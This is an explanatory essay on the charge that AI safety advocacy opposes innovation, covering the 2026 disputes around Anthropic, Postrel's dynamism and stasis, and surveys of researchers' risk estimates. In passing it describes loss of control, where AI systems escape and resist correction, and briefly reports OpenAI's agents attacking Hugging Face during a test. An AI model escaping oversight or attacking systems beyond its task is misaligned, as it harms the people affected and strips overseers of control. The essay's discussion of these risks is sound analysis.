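# Is AI safety advocacy anti-innovation, and can superhuman AI coexist with open competition?

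## What are AI safety advocates accused of?

Catastrophe-focused AI safety advocates argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and they want action to prevent it. Some want outside testing of new AI systems, others want companies to develop them more slowly, and others want development to stop. Critics, including investors, start-up founders, politicians and some AI researchers, often accuse the advocates of opposing innovation. The accusation dates back to at least 2023 and became an issue in US national politics in the autumn of 2026.

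Most of the warnings concern superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Journalists usually call it "superintelligence", which Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) defines slightly more strongly as AI more intelligent than humans in all domains. Advocates fear it for two main reasons. One is misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The two risks need different remedies. A law that keeps dangerous systems away from terrorists reduces misuse but does little about loss of control, because a system could also escape from a careful owner.

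Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, make both problems harder. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Once it has published the parameters, it has no such control over other people's copies. Many critics of the safety movement value open-weight models for this same lack of control, which lets anyone build on them without permission.

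### The quarrel of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which Amodei runs and which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In posts reproduced at length in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a research lead still at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he thought the risk from present models was low. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic answered that it had some of the strongest safeguards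 in the industry.

Within a week Amodei had published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had endorsed the idea. The reaction against all this was just as quick. President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, argued that effective altruists were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement, and many of its members now give priority to the risk of human extinction.)

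In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from X by keyword search and sorted them into nine lines of attack. They included claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left" and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Posts making each of these attacks spiked after Coxon's resignation. Much of the posting came from accounts with ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups that the AI industry supports, although commentators with no known industry ties also posted heavily. Johnston runs The Midas Project, an advocacy group, and has campaigned against Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer. He also picked the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his count can show who posted heavily but not what share of all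 critics have money at stake.

The critics similarly claim that an organised network managed the publicity around Coxon's announcement. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power* reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published its article about 18 minutes before the announcement, that professional safety advocates were among the first to share the posts, and that one investor, Jaan Tallinn, is linked to the early funding of both Anthropic and several of those advocates' organisations. The piece concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. Ben Goertzel (2026), a long-time researcher on human-level AI, also thinks that a network managed the publicity, but in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* he calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt". Both camps, then, run campaigns with rich backers, which is a reason to check their claims but very little evidence of whether they are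 true.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The sides became harder to tell apart in November. On the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories point out that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is not a safe AI company, but do not ask for a pause, a law or any other specific action.

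About 90 people signed. Many are well-known safety advocates, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and several leaders of PauseAI. But the signatories also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement for the fastest possible AI development, the programmer George Hotz, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the open-source platform Hugging Face. In *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Dellinger (2026) attributes this range of signatories to the vague wording. He notes that Verdon objects to Anthropic potentially locking its competitors into safety requirements, while a safety advocate is more likely to object that Anthropic does not follow its own requirements.

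The accusation about pledges has a clear basis. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to unilaterally pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* recounts. The accusation about lobbying is more contested. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger sympathetic to the safety movement who writes as thezvi, describes a leaked draft bill of Anthropic's that would have overridden a significant part of state law. He was not sure that it was better than no bill. He also reports Amodei's defence, which lists decisions such as delaying a model called Mythos and supporting export controls, and he accepts that these hurt the company considerably. This mixed record does not establish the motive that the signatories allege,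 an "attempt to amass power".

The episode does show that the charge of writing rules for one's own benefit comes from more than just people who want AI to develop faster. An essayist in Dossier missed this when he divided the "doomers" into those who want Anthropic to control AI and those who want to shut AI down. He put the people behind the statement in the second group, where Verdon and Hotz plainly do not belong.

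### The parties

The dispute over AI has more than two sides. Effective accelerationists, Verdon's movement, want AI to advance as fast as possible because they expect it to solve more problems than it creates. The group that Texas Public Radio calls the "tech right" shares their dislike of regulation and also argues that rules would give China the lead. Its best-known figures are the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. The populist right, whose leading voices include the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, distrusts the AI companies and wants development to go more slowly.

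Safety advocates are split too. Amodei has said that pacing AI does not mean stopping it. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* that regulation is not enough and that he wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on the most advanced work. Critics who have read only one of them will misdescribe the other.

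Another group rejects the warnings of extinction but does not want less regulation. Researchers in AI ethics care mainly about harms that AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and fraud. In Prospect, one writer calls the idea of all-powerful AI a myth that the industry has cultivated. He quotes the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks that rules for "a future fantasy" would distract governments from existing technology. People in this camp accuse safety advocates of believing the companies' advertising, but do not usually accuse them of opposing innovation.

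### From the pause letter to the present

The argument took its current shape in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*. The laboratories did not pause. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it.

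Andreessen replied for the other side in "Why AI Will Save the World", published that June, and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October. In the manifesto, he presents technology as the main source of human progress and names "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the ideas he considers enemies. Critics who accuse safety advocates of being against technology have relied on the manifesto ever since.

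By 2025, both the demands and the accusations had become stronger. That October, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that the prohibition was to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The same month, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and Amodei responded with a statement that AI should be a force for progress.

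In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a call to pace development, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Coxon resigned in September, and the MisAnthropic Statement appeared in November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that on 30 November Amodei published his second essay on pacing and disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next model. Amodei now wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

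### Four charges

People who call safety advocates "anti-innovation" usually combine several accusations. At least four are worth separating, because evidence for one may not support another.

**They dislike technology.** The crude version of this accusation is about advocates' temperament. A better version borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, in which a society improves through decentralised trial and error with no fixed end state, and stasis, the ideal of a stable or centrally directed society. On this version, an advocate can like technology and still oppose progress, because he wants somebody to decide in advance where progress should lead.

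**They reject all risk.** Critics say advocates demand proof of safety before anyone may proceed, which hardly any useful technology could have supplied. The 2025 call for a prohibition gives this charge some support, but Amodei has written that risks can never fall "to precisely zero" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Advocates may also be as willing to take risks as their critics but think the danger from AI is more likely. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction for better medicine may still refuse a one-in-ten chance, which is roughly the low end of Hubinger's estimate.

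**They want central control.** The essayist in Dossier makes this charge at length. He points to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal to gather AI chips in declared facilities and monitor their use, and to a plan by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI for one international project with exclusive rights to the most advanced research. He worries that advocates would prevent one concentration of power, where a few people, firms or governments hold power that others can no longer check, by creating another. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder whose reaction appears in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), makes the same criticism of Amodei's milder plan. He objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

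**They serve established companies.** Economists call it regulatory capture when regulated firms bend the rules to their own advantage. A testing regime takes money and time, and a large company can spare both more easily than a challenger can. Sacks calls Amodei's preferred system a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences, and Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reproduces his prediction that models would queue in the same way. A Hot Air columnist adds in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that the outside evaluators Amodei wants would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

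These charges are not very consistent with one another. The Hot Air columnist observes that Anthropic is not arguing for AI development to stop, and a firm that wants rules so that it can sell more AI can hardly dislike the technology. Krueger's moratorium would stop Anthropic along with everyone else, so it would be a poor way to help established AI companies. A critic can plausibly make the first charge against Krueger or the fourth against Amodei, but cannot easily make both against the same person.

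### Motives, proposals and effects

Each of the charges can also be about advocates' motives, their proposals or the effects of those proposals, and Sacks's remarks show how easily a speaker moves from one to another. In May 2025 he granted that loss of control was a legitimate worry but questioned Anthropic's motives, saying that the company was exaggerating the worry and suggesting that it had "an agenda". In August 2026 he addressed a proposal, describing the planned regulator as an agency that tests and approves models before release. His forecast that such an agency would slow American companies "horribly" and let China win was about effects.

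Accusations about motives, proposals and effects each require different evidence. Evidence of motives, if there is any, comes from private documents and from what people give up for their beliefs. Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged after years of covering technology companies that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". If he is right, the accusation of bad faith fails, but that doesn't show whether a licensing agency is a good idea. Judging a proposal requires reading it to see who would decide what, and whether anyone could overrule them. Effects are even harder to judge, because a sincere advocate can back a modest rule that ends up shutting out newcomers, and a self-interested company can back one that happens to prevent a disaster.

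### Would open competition survive?

The critics' own ideal is open competition, in which newcomers may compete under the same general rules as everyone else. The essayist in Dossier wants Americans to "compete on a free and fair playing field" and regards open-weight models as a natural check on central power. Open competition protects against concentrated power only under conditions that people seldom state when the competitors are ordinary firms. No competitor must get so far ahead that the others together cannot constrain it, and the competitors must check one another in practice rather than collude. If the point of competition is that people can act on their own plans, people must also still be taking part.

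Superhuman AI could upset any of these. In its filing for the stock market listing, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and Mint reports that Claude accounted for more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. If such a cycle speeds up, a small lead might grow into one that nobody can close. For now, Amodei says, the top American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. It is unclear whether the gaps will stay that short once AI systems do most of the research. If they widen, critics could lose the competition they wanted to protect even after defeating every safety law. Advocates who want a single authority over AI will lose one of their better arguments if the gaps stay short.

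## What do dynamism and stasis mean?

Virginia Postrel was editing the libertarian magazine *Reason* when she published *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). She had noticed a new division in American politics as early as 1990, according to *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel* (Kabaservice, 2025). By the time of the book, she thought attitudes to change were replacing left and right as the dividing line in politics. Her opening example is a 1995 debate on CNN's *Crossfire*. The producers sat Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against new technology, on the left and the conservative Pat Buchanan on the right. Rifkin described the high-tech economy as a cruel destroyer of jobs. Buchanan told him that he sounded like a Pat Buchanan column, and the two men agreed for much of the programme.

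### Two views of change

Postrel uses "dynamism" to mean "evolution through variation, feedback, and adaptation." People try things, others respond, and whatever works spreads until somebody improves on it. Stasists want the future to match a picture somebody chose in advance, and Postrel divides them into reactionaries and technocrats.

Reactionaries value stability, and their model of a stable society usually comes from the past. Buchanan missed the world in which his father lived in one place and kept one job all his life. The environmentalist Kirkpatrick Sale proposed self-sufficient towns of 5,000 to 10,000 people. Technocrats value control, and they like progress as long as someone is in charge of it. During an oil shortage in 1974, officials in the Nixon administration drew up a plan to ration petrol. Each driver would get up to 41 gallons a month, or 37 in cities with fair public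 transport and 33 in cities with good public transport. Postrel finds it remarkable that this once seemed routine, even under a Republican president.

She considers technocracy the subtler and much more common kind of stasis. *HUMAN EXISTENCE IS THE STRUGGLE BETWEEN SECURITY AND FREEDOM* (2026) quotes a podcast interview in which she sums up the technocrat's attitude to change as "we want it to look exactly the way we want it to look". She does not think the early planners were stupid. They had watched railways and steel companies plan enormous enterprises and concluded that governments could plan a whole economy the same way.

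### Hayek and the knowledge problem

Postrel's main reason for preferring undirected change comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows about some particular shop, machine, customer or taste. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot easily put it into words. Lynne Kiesling applies this argument to technology in *Progress and Its Enemies*, reasoning that no single authority can gather everything that bears on whether an invention will succeed, so the people with direct experience should be free to try it and adapt.

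A sympathetic review, also called *The Future and Its Enemies*, quotes one of Postrel's best examples. In 1910 the lawyer Louis Brandeis persuaded the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways, to refuse them any increase in freight rates. He accepted that their costs were rising but said that "scientific management" would make up the difference, and an expert witness put the possible savings at a million dollars a day. The railway managers knew their business better than Brandeis did but could not explain it as well. By 1917–18 the railways were in such financial trouble that the federal government temporarily took them over. It soon raised rates by about as much as the companies had requested since 1910. The case shows how an articulate outsider can defeat people who know more than he does, though a single case cannot establish how often regulators go wrong.

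More computing power would not have helped Brandeis much. The Daily Economy's *Embrace Dynamism* describes Hayek's problem as one of knowledge rather than computation, because planners lack the facts, and calculating faster with the wrong facts still gives the wrong answer.

### Five characteristics of good rules

Dynamists want rules too. In *The Bonds of Life*, a Reason article adapted from her book, Postrel lists five characteristics of the rules that help a society learn.

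1. They let people act on their own knowledge. When the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York in 1966, the state required him to pass a test in finger waving and reverse pincurling, techniques that he had spent his career replacing. He and his customers knew more about what they wanted than the examiners did.
2. They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways. A shipping container may hold chainsaws or Barbie dolls, and it moves from train to lorry to ship in the same way. Traditional contract law similarly has one set of principles for everyone, rather than one for landlords and another for tenants.
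3. They let people make commitments that others can understand, rely on and enforce. A family with a secure title to its house can mortgage it to start a business. In Peru, the economist Hernando de Soto found owners without titles who could not do this, and who dared not let a room in case the tenant claimed to own it.
4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback. A manufacturer may launch a paper towel that does not fit ordinary racks, but shoppers may ignore it and a rival may sell a better one. Postrel adds that nobody should have the privilege of experimenting while protected from the effects of failure.
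5. They provide a framework within which people can create narrower rules that compete with one another. McDonald's can insist on the same menu everywhere because diners who dislike it can eat somewhere else.

The narrower rules can be very strict. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, were overfishing their waters and sometimes fighting over them. Their cooperative experimented for more than ten years before settling on a system that gives each boat turns at every fishing site. Postrel, who takes this case from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, approves of the system even though it assigns each fisher a place to fish. The fishers designed it themselves, using knowledge of the sites that no official had, and national law merely allowed them to do so.

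All five concern how people make decisions, not which decisions are good. In Mere Orthodoxy, Matthew Lee Anderson objects that Postrel worries a central authority might use biotechnology to impose one model of humanity, but cannot say which model people should choose for themselves. She would presumably answer that they need not all choose the same one. That answer works well for hairstyles and fairly well for most medicine, but less well for a technology that affects everyone whether they choose it or not.

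### What the distinction does not mean

Some of Postrel's admirers have turned the distinction back into one between left and right. In a 2012 column that TechFreedom reproduces, George Will wrote that progressives "crave social stasis" and that conservatives welcome change. Postrel's book does not support this reading. Buchanan is one of its leading stasists, and Postrel describes how he joined Rifkin, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the feminist Gloria Steinem and the antifeminist Phyllis Schlafly in signing a 1994 letter against a world trade agreement.

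Some stasists want the economy to grow. The followers of Ross Perot, a businessman who ran for president in 1992, wanted more growth, but from large, predictable companies like the old IBM. Kiesling says stasis is compatible with growth as long as the growth follows a known path. A government could therefore plan a rapid expansion of AI, choose the companies and set the targets, and still be stasist.

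*Enemies of the Stasis*, a review from the free-market think tank CEI, questions whether many people are dynamists or stasists by conviction. On its account, people welcome change when they expect it to serve their core values and resist it when they expect the opposite. The American left, for example, was optimistic about the future while it believed that the future belonged to the left. If this is right, a person's opposition to one technology is weak evidence about his attitude to others, and critics need to look at more than a safety advocate's views on AI before they call him an enemy of progress.

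### Three hard cases

The distinction is easiest to apply to examples like Sassoon's test. Building codes, drug regulators and antitrust orders are harder to classify, because each restricts some people's freedom to protect others or better inform their choices.

The building code is the easiest case. Reason's article praises San Francisco at the turn of the twentieth century, where legal rules were strict but general. The city had regular blocks and small lots, within which owners chose between detached and row houses and decided where to put shops. Later generations found the houses easy to adapt. By this standard, a code can require every wall to hold back a fire for an hour, since builders may meet the requirement however they like. If it requires brick, it shuts out materials that nobody has yet invented. The process for getting permission to build also matters. In Peru, de Soto's team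 found that acquiring state wasteland and the permits to build modest homes on it would take 83 months, according to a passage quoted in the review of *The Future and Its Enemies*. Even sensible safety standards would do little good if most people had to build illegally to avoid the wait.

A drug regulator that must approve every product looks much more stasist. Postrel complains that technocracy makes people with new ideas justify them to boards and commissions, and she counts the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example. Her main case is a medical device, the silicone breast implant. In 1992 the FDA suspended most sales of the implants but kept them available for reconstruction after a mastectomy. Its commissioner, David Kessler, wrote that the law "requires a positive demonstration of safety" and denied that he was making any judgement about values. But he had made one by treating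 reconstruction as a benefit and enlargement as none.

That is a good criticism of Kessler but a weaker one of drug approval in general. A diner knows by the end of the meal whether he liked it, but a patient who recovers often cannot tell whether the drug cured him, and a side effect may take years to appear. Without controlled trials, people could experiment in the market for decades and learn very little. A dynamist could accept compulsory trials and honest labels while leaving the final choice to patients and their doctors. This would work reasonably well for a drug that endangers only the person who takes it, but less well for an antibiotic, because careless use breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people.

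Postrel's principles seem to allow more antitrust enforcement than her examples suggest. She lists antitrust laws among the tools that people have used "to harass retail innovators". But she also says that dynamic systems have no permanent winners, and she quotes the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who thinks it essential to capitalism that investors cannot stop at least some others from proving them wrong. A company that pays every distributor to refuse a rival's goods can stop that rival from proving it wrong. A court that orders the company to stop is applying a general rule to a particular offender, much as it does when it enforces a contract. Breaking up a chain of shops because its low prices hurt older shops would instead protect the losers from competition. Her principles also give courts a reason for caution, because a judge has to estimate how the market would have developed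 without the company's conduct, and Hayek would doubt that any judge can know this.

### Experiments that harm other people

The antibiotic points to a wider objection to dynamism, which runs as follows:

1. Trial and error reliably improves a society only when the people who suffer from an error can make the experimenter stop or pay.
2. Some experiments harm people who never agreed to take part and who can do neither.
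3. Some of these harms are irreversible, so a later correction comes too late.
4. Therefore, a society sometimes has to restrict an experiment before it takes place.

Marc Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with Britain's "red flag" laws, which required a man carrying a flag to walk ahead of a vehicle. *The red flag (not that one)* (John Q, 2026) gives the history of these laws and the speed limits that followed. Parliament passed the laws because of steam traction engines and dropped the flag in 1878, before anyone had built a petrol car. Drivers largely ignored the later speed limits, and the government abolished them in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists, though barely 10 per cent of households owned a car. A limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas followed in 1935, and deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in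 the first year. One year's fall cannot establish how much the limit contributed, but the 1934 figures are enough to support the second premise.

A dynamist can accept nearly all of this. Drivers who kill pedestrians without facing any consequences are experimenting while protected from failure, which Postrel's rules forbid. The 30-mile limit is also the kind of rule she recommends, since it applies to every driver and leaves the design of cars to their makers. Britain arrived at it by trial and error, imposing the limit after seeing the results of having none. Restrictions can also harm people who did not choose them, such as patients who die waiting for a regulator to approve a drug. On this view, unchosen harms call for better general rules, such as speed limits and liability for damage, but do not justify central planning.

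I think the reply works for cars and most other technologies, but it is much weaker where a harm is both irreversible and very large. The pedestrians killed in 1934 could not be brought back, but the country survived to change the law. An accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Postrel asks her readers whether they see mistakes as "permanent disasters, or the correctable by-products of experimentation". She treats the answer as a sign of temperament, but it also depends on facts about each technology. Someone can relish experiments in fashion, housing and computing and still think a few experiments allow no second try. Critics can fairly ask that person for good evidence, because opponents of almost any invention can claim its dangers are irreversible.

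### Change that outruns commitments

David Manheim, who writes about cooperation and technological risk, accepts much of Postrel's case. He thinks governments obstruct too much useful building, such as housing and energy projects. But he objects that very fast change can destroy the conditions her own rules depend on.

His first premise is that enduring commitments and competing sets of rules need a fairly predictable world. People will not promise much if they cannot foresee the conditions in which they must keep it, and they cannot choose between sets of rules that never last long enough to show results. Manheim supports this with game theory. Players who meet repeatedly under stable rules can learn to cooperate even when luck affects each round, if they know the rough odds. If the rewards keep changing unpredictably, what they learned in earlier rounds stops being useful.

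The second premise is that sufficiently rapid technological change has this effect on society. Manheim draws on Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), which argued that accelerating change disorients and overloads people, and that societies become unstable unless they manage its pace. Manheim's third premise is that advanced AI may bring such change to many parts of life at once. It follows that unlimited freedom for AI developers could reduce everyone else's ability to plan, trade and experiment. He concludes that people should decide collectively whether to build AI that is smarter than humans, rather than leave that decision to whoever is most willing to take risks.

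The Alanya fishers show why time matters. They needed more than ten years to work out their system, and they probably would not have agreed on one in that time if the boats, the fish and the buyers had all changed every season.

Postrel's best answer to Manheim is an analogy borrowed from Stewart Brand's work on buildings. Furniture is easy to move and foundations are very hard to alter, so a good building keeps them separate and lets people rearrange one without disturbing the other. The basic rules of property and contract are a society's foundations. They should change slowly, if at all, so they must be very general. People can then revise the more specific rules built on them as often as they like. The law has to be predictable, but products and prices do not. Postrel's summary of *The Future & Its Enemies* (1998) describes enterprise "operating under predictable rules" and producing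 progress that nobody could predict. Companies that face an uncertain future can also sign shorter contracts or agree in advance how they will renegotiate.

This answers much of Manheim's case. He suggests that two decades of upheaval from the internet and social media arguably proved Toffler right, but contracts and competing institutions still worked at the end of them. He also does not estimate how fast is too fast. Toffler's argument is a problem for planners too, since he expected technocracy to fail by reacting too slowly. Manheim agrees and does not want a technocratic solution, but he does not explain how people would make the collective decision he calls for.

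He may still be right about the foundations, because general rules keep working through rapid change only if somebody can still enforce them. A contract is worth something because a court can find the person who broke it and make him pay. If AI systems made most agreements, faster than any court could follow and for owners nobody could identify, contract law might remain in force without protecting anyone.

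### Postrel on AI

In a 2026 podcast with Brink Lindsey, *Virginia Postrel on everyday ambition, everyday abundance*, Postrel complained that people talk about AI and computers "as if that's the only technology in the world" and know little about where ordinary things such as textiles come from. This complaint does not commit her to any view of AI regulation. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, applied the distinction between dynamism and stasis to AI safety in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). She also made explicit a condition that Postrel had left unstated, which is that a dynamic society needs human agency, people's ability to act on their own plans and influence where their society goes.

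## Are AI safety advocates against technology?

Opposing AI alone is weak evidence of opposing technology in general, and safety advocates' views on other technologies suggest that they don't. Manheim, for example, wants governments to allow more building, and Holly Elmore, who has led the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks technological progress as a whole has so far done more good than harm.

Some advocates are also more excited about AI than their critics are. In October 2024 Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", which imagines AI compressing a century of scientific progress into about a decade. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) argues that people pay far too much attention to AI's risks, but ranks Amodei's essay among the most concrete accounts of what AI could achieve. It complains, with some justice, that most people who warn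 about AI mention its benefits only vaguely. The employees who called for slower development in July 2026 fit that description. Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* counts more than 1,250 of them, and quotes their hope for a "dramatically better future" alongside their request for "the option to buy time".

People with these worries also founded at least four leading AI companies. Shane Legg of DeepMind, Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, all called superhuman AI a danger to humanity years before their companies built anything close to it. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* complained that the front-runners in the race "are all AI Safety companies" and that the safety community had created the race it feared. If the commenter is right, the founders were reckless,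 but they can hardly have disliked technology.

### What surveys show

Founders and campaigners have reasons to sound reasonable in public, so anonymous surveys are a useful check. The best known comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in December 2024 AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts had 1,580 respondents. It released their answers in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

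Respondents were asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was about 18 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

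The low response rate is a problem if worried researchers were more likely to reply, which is hard to check. The sample also probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less. Wording can also affect the answers a great deal. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. Their answers about extinction seem to depend less on wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four wordings used in 2023 produced a median of 5 per cent, and the other produced 10 per cent.

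The same researchers expected AI to be good on the whole. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents gave on average a 52 per cent chance that human-level AI would be good or extremely good for humanity, and a 27 per cent chance that it would be bad or extremely bad. AI Impacts asked 675 of them what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35 per cent chose slower, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster. At least half of all respondents put the chance of something like extinction at 5 per cent or more. If the 675 were typical, at least 15 per cent of respondents must therefore have seen a risk that high and still not chosen slower progress.

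Opinion may have shifted since then. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, and almost 40 per cent wanted the most advanced development to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey also found that 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping. This may well be the same survey, with those who wanted to stop included in the figure. A sample of 103 is too small to establish a trend, and AI Impacts had asked a different question, about all AI progress over five years.

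Most AI researchers are not campaigners, and the campaigners are more pessimistic. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median 25 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. But their questionnaire covered risks, dates and spending priorities, so the results don't show how they feel about nuclear power or genetically modified crops. A survey of their views on such technologies would test whether they are against technology far better than any of these surveys do.

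The general public seems to have a similar mix of hope and caution. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI development to slow but not stop, and are optimistic about the scientific advances it might bring.

### Why should AI be the exception?

A fair critic may accept all this and still ask why advocates who like technology in general make an exception of AI. In *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, Siefring puts AI in the same tradition as the printing press, electricity and antibiotics, each of which unsettled people and greatly expanded what they could do. The Foundation for American Innovation's critic adds that no earlier general-purpose technology met with "such obsession over its risks".

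Elmore replies that this reasoning contains a "bucket error". Anna Salamon coined the term for the mistake of treating separate things as one. Her example is a little girl who misspells a word and tearfully denies it, because she thinks that a person who misspells words cannot become a writer. Elmore thinks people make the same mistake about technology. A glucose monitor that keeps diabetics alive has little in common with a computer virus that damages other people's property, except that both increase somebody's abilities, so the good record of "technology" is little evidence that the next one will be good. She points out that people who recite this record tend to leave out nuclear bombs and chemical weapons, and she doubts that restricting those has held the world back. AI is a technology, but she thinks that one could equally call it a weapon or, once it is advanced enough, an "alien mind".

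Her critics have two good answers. First, they can treat the record as a presumption rather than a law. Most people believe that lying is wrong but occasionally justified, and they demand a strong reason before they tell a lie. A similar presumption in favour of new technology would guard against a common bias, since people often fear inventions that they later use without a thought. Second, they can object to Elmore's alternatives. Nobody has a superhuman AI to test, so classifying it as a "weapon" assumes the conclusion. On this view, only the broad category has enough examples to learn from.

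Elmore's argument rebuts the charge that advocates oppose technology, because a person can consistently welcome nearly all technology and oppose one kind. But it gives no reason to think that AI is a kind to oppose. Advocates need evidence about AI itself to show that, and critics are entitled to ask for it. Even a critic who expects AI to be good must ask whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

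Opponents of regulation make exceptions too. In *AI #132 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz mocks people who hate safety rules but make an exception for the one thing that frightens them personally, and rarely for machines smarter than themselves. His example is Matt Parlmer, whose exception came from a physical danger that Mowshowitz accepts as real.

### Safety as part of progress

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and wants more of it, does not think AI needs to be an exception. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he argues that safety is one of the things progress has achieved. For most of history, a person could die at any age from malaria, a shipwreck or a mining accident. Technology removed many of these dangers and added others, such as exploding boilers, which engineers then learned to prevent. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals.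 Early X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many had to have hands amputated. Trial and error eventually made such things safe, but only after people had been hurt, so societies began to test drugs and inspect buildings in advance. Crawford sees early work on AI safety as the next step.

He calls his approach "solutionism". Its supporters eagerly look for risks and then try to solve them, while complacent optimists dismiss the risks and defeatists see them as a reason to give up. He is critical of safety culture in general, which he blames for stunting nuclear power and delaying medical treatments. He also recalls that in the 1820s, before any passenger locomotive service existed, a British writer hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour.

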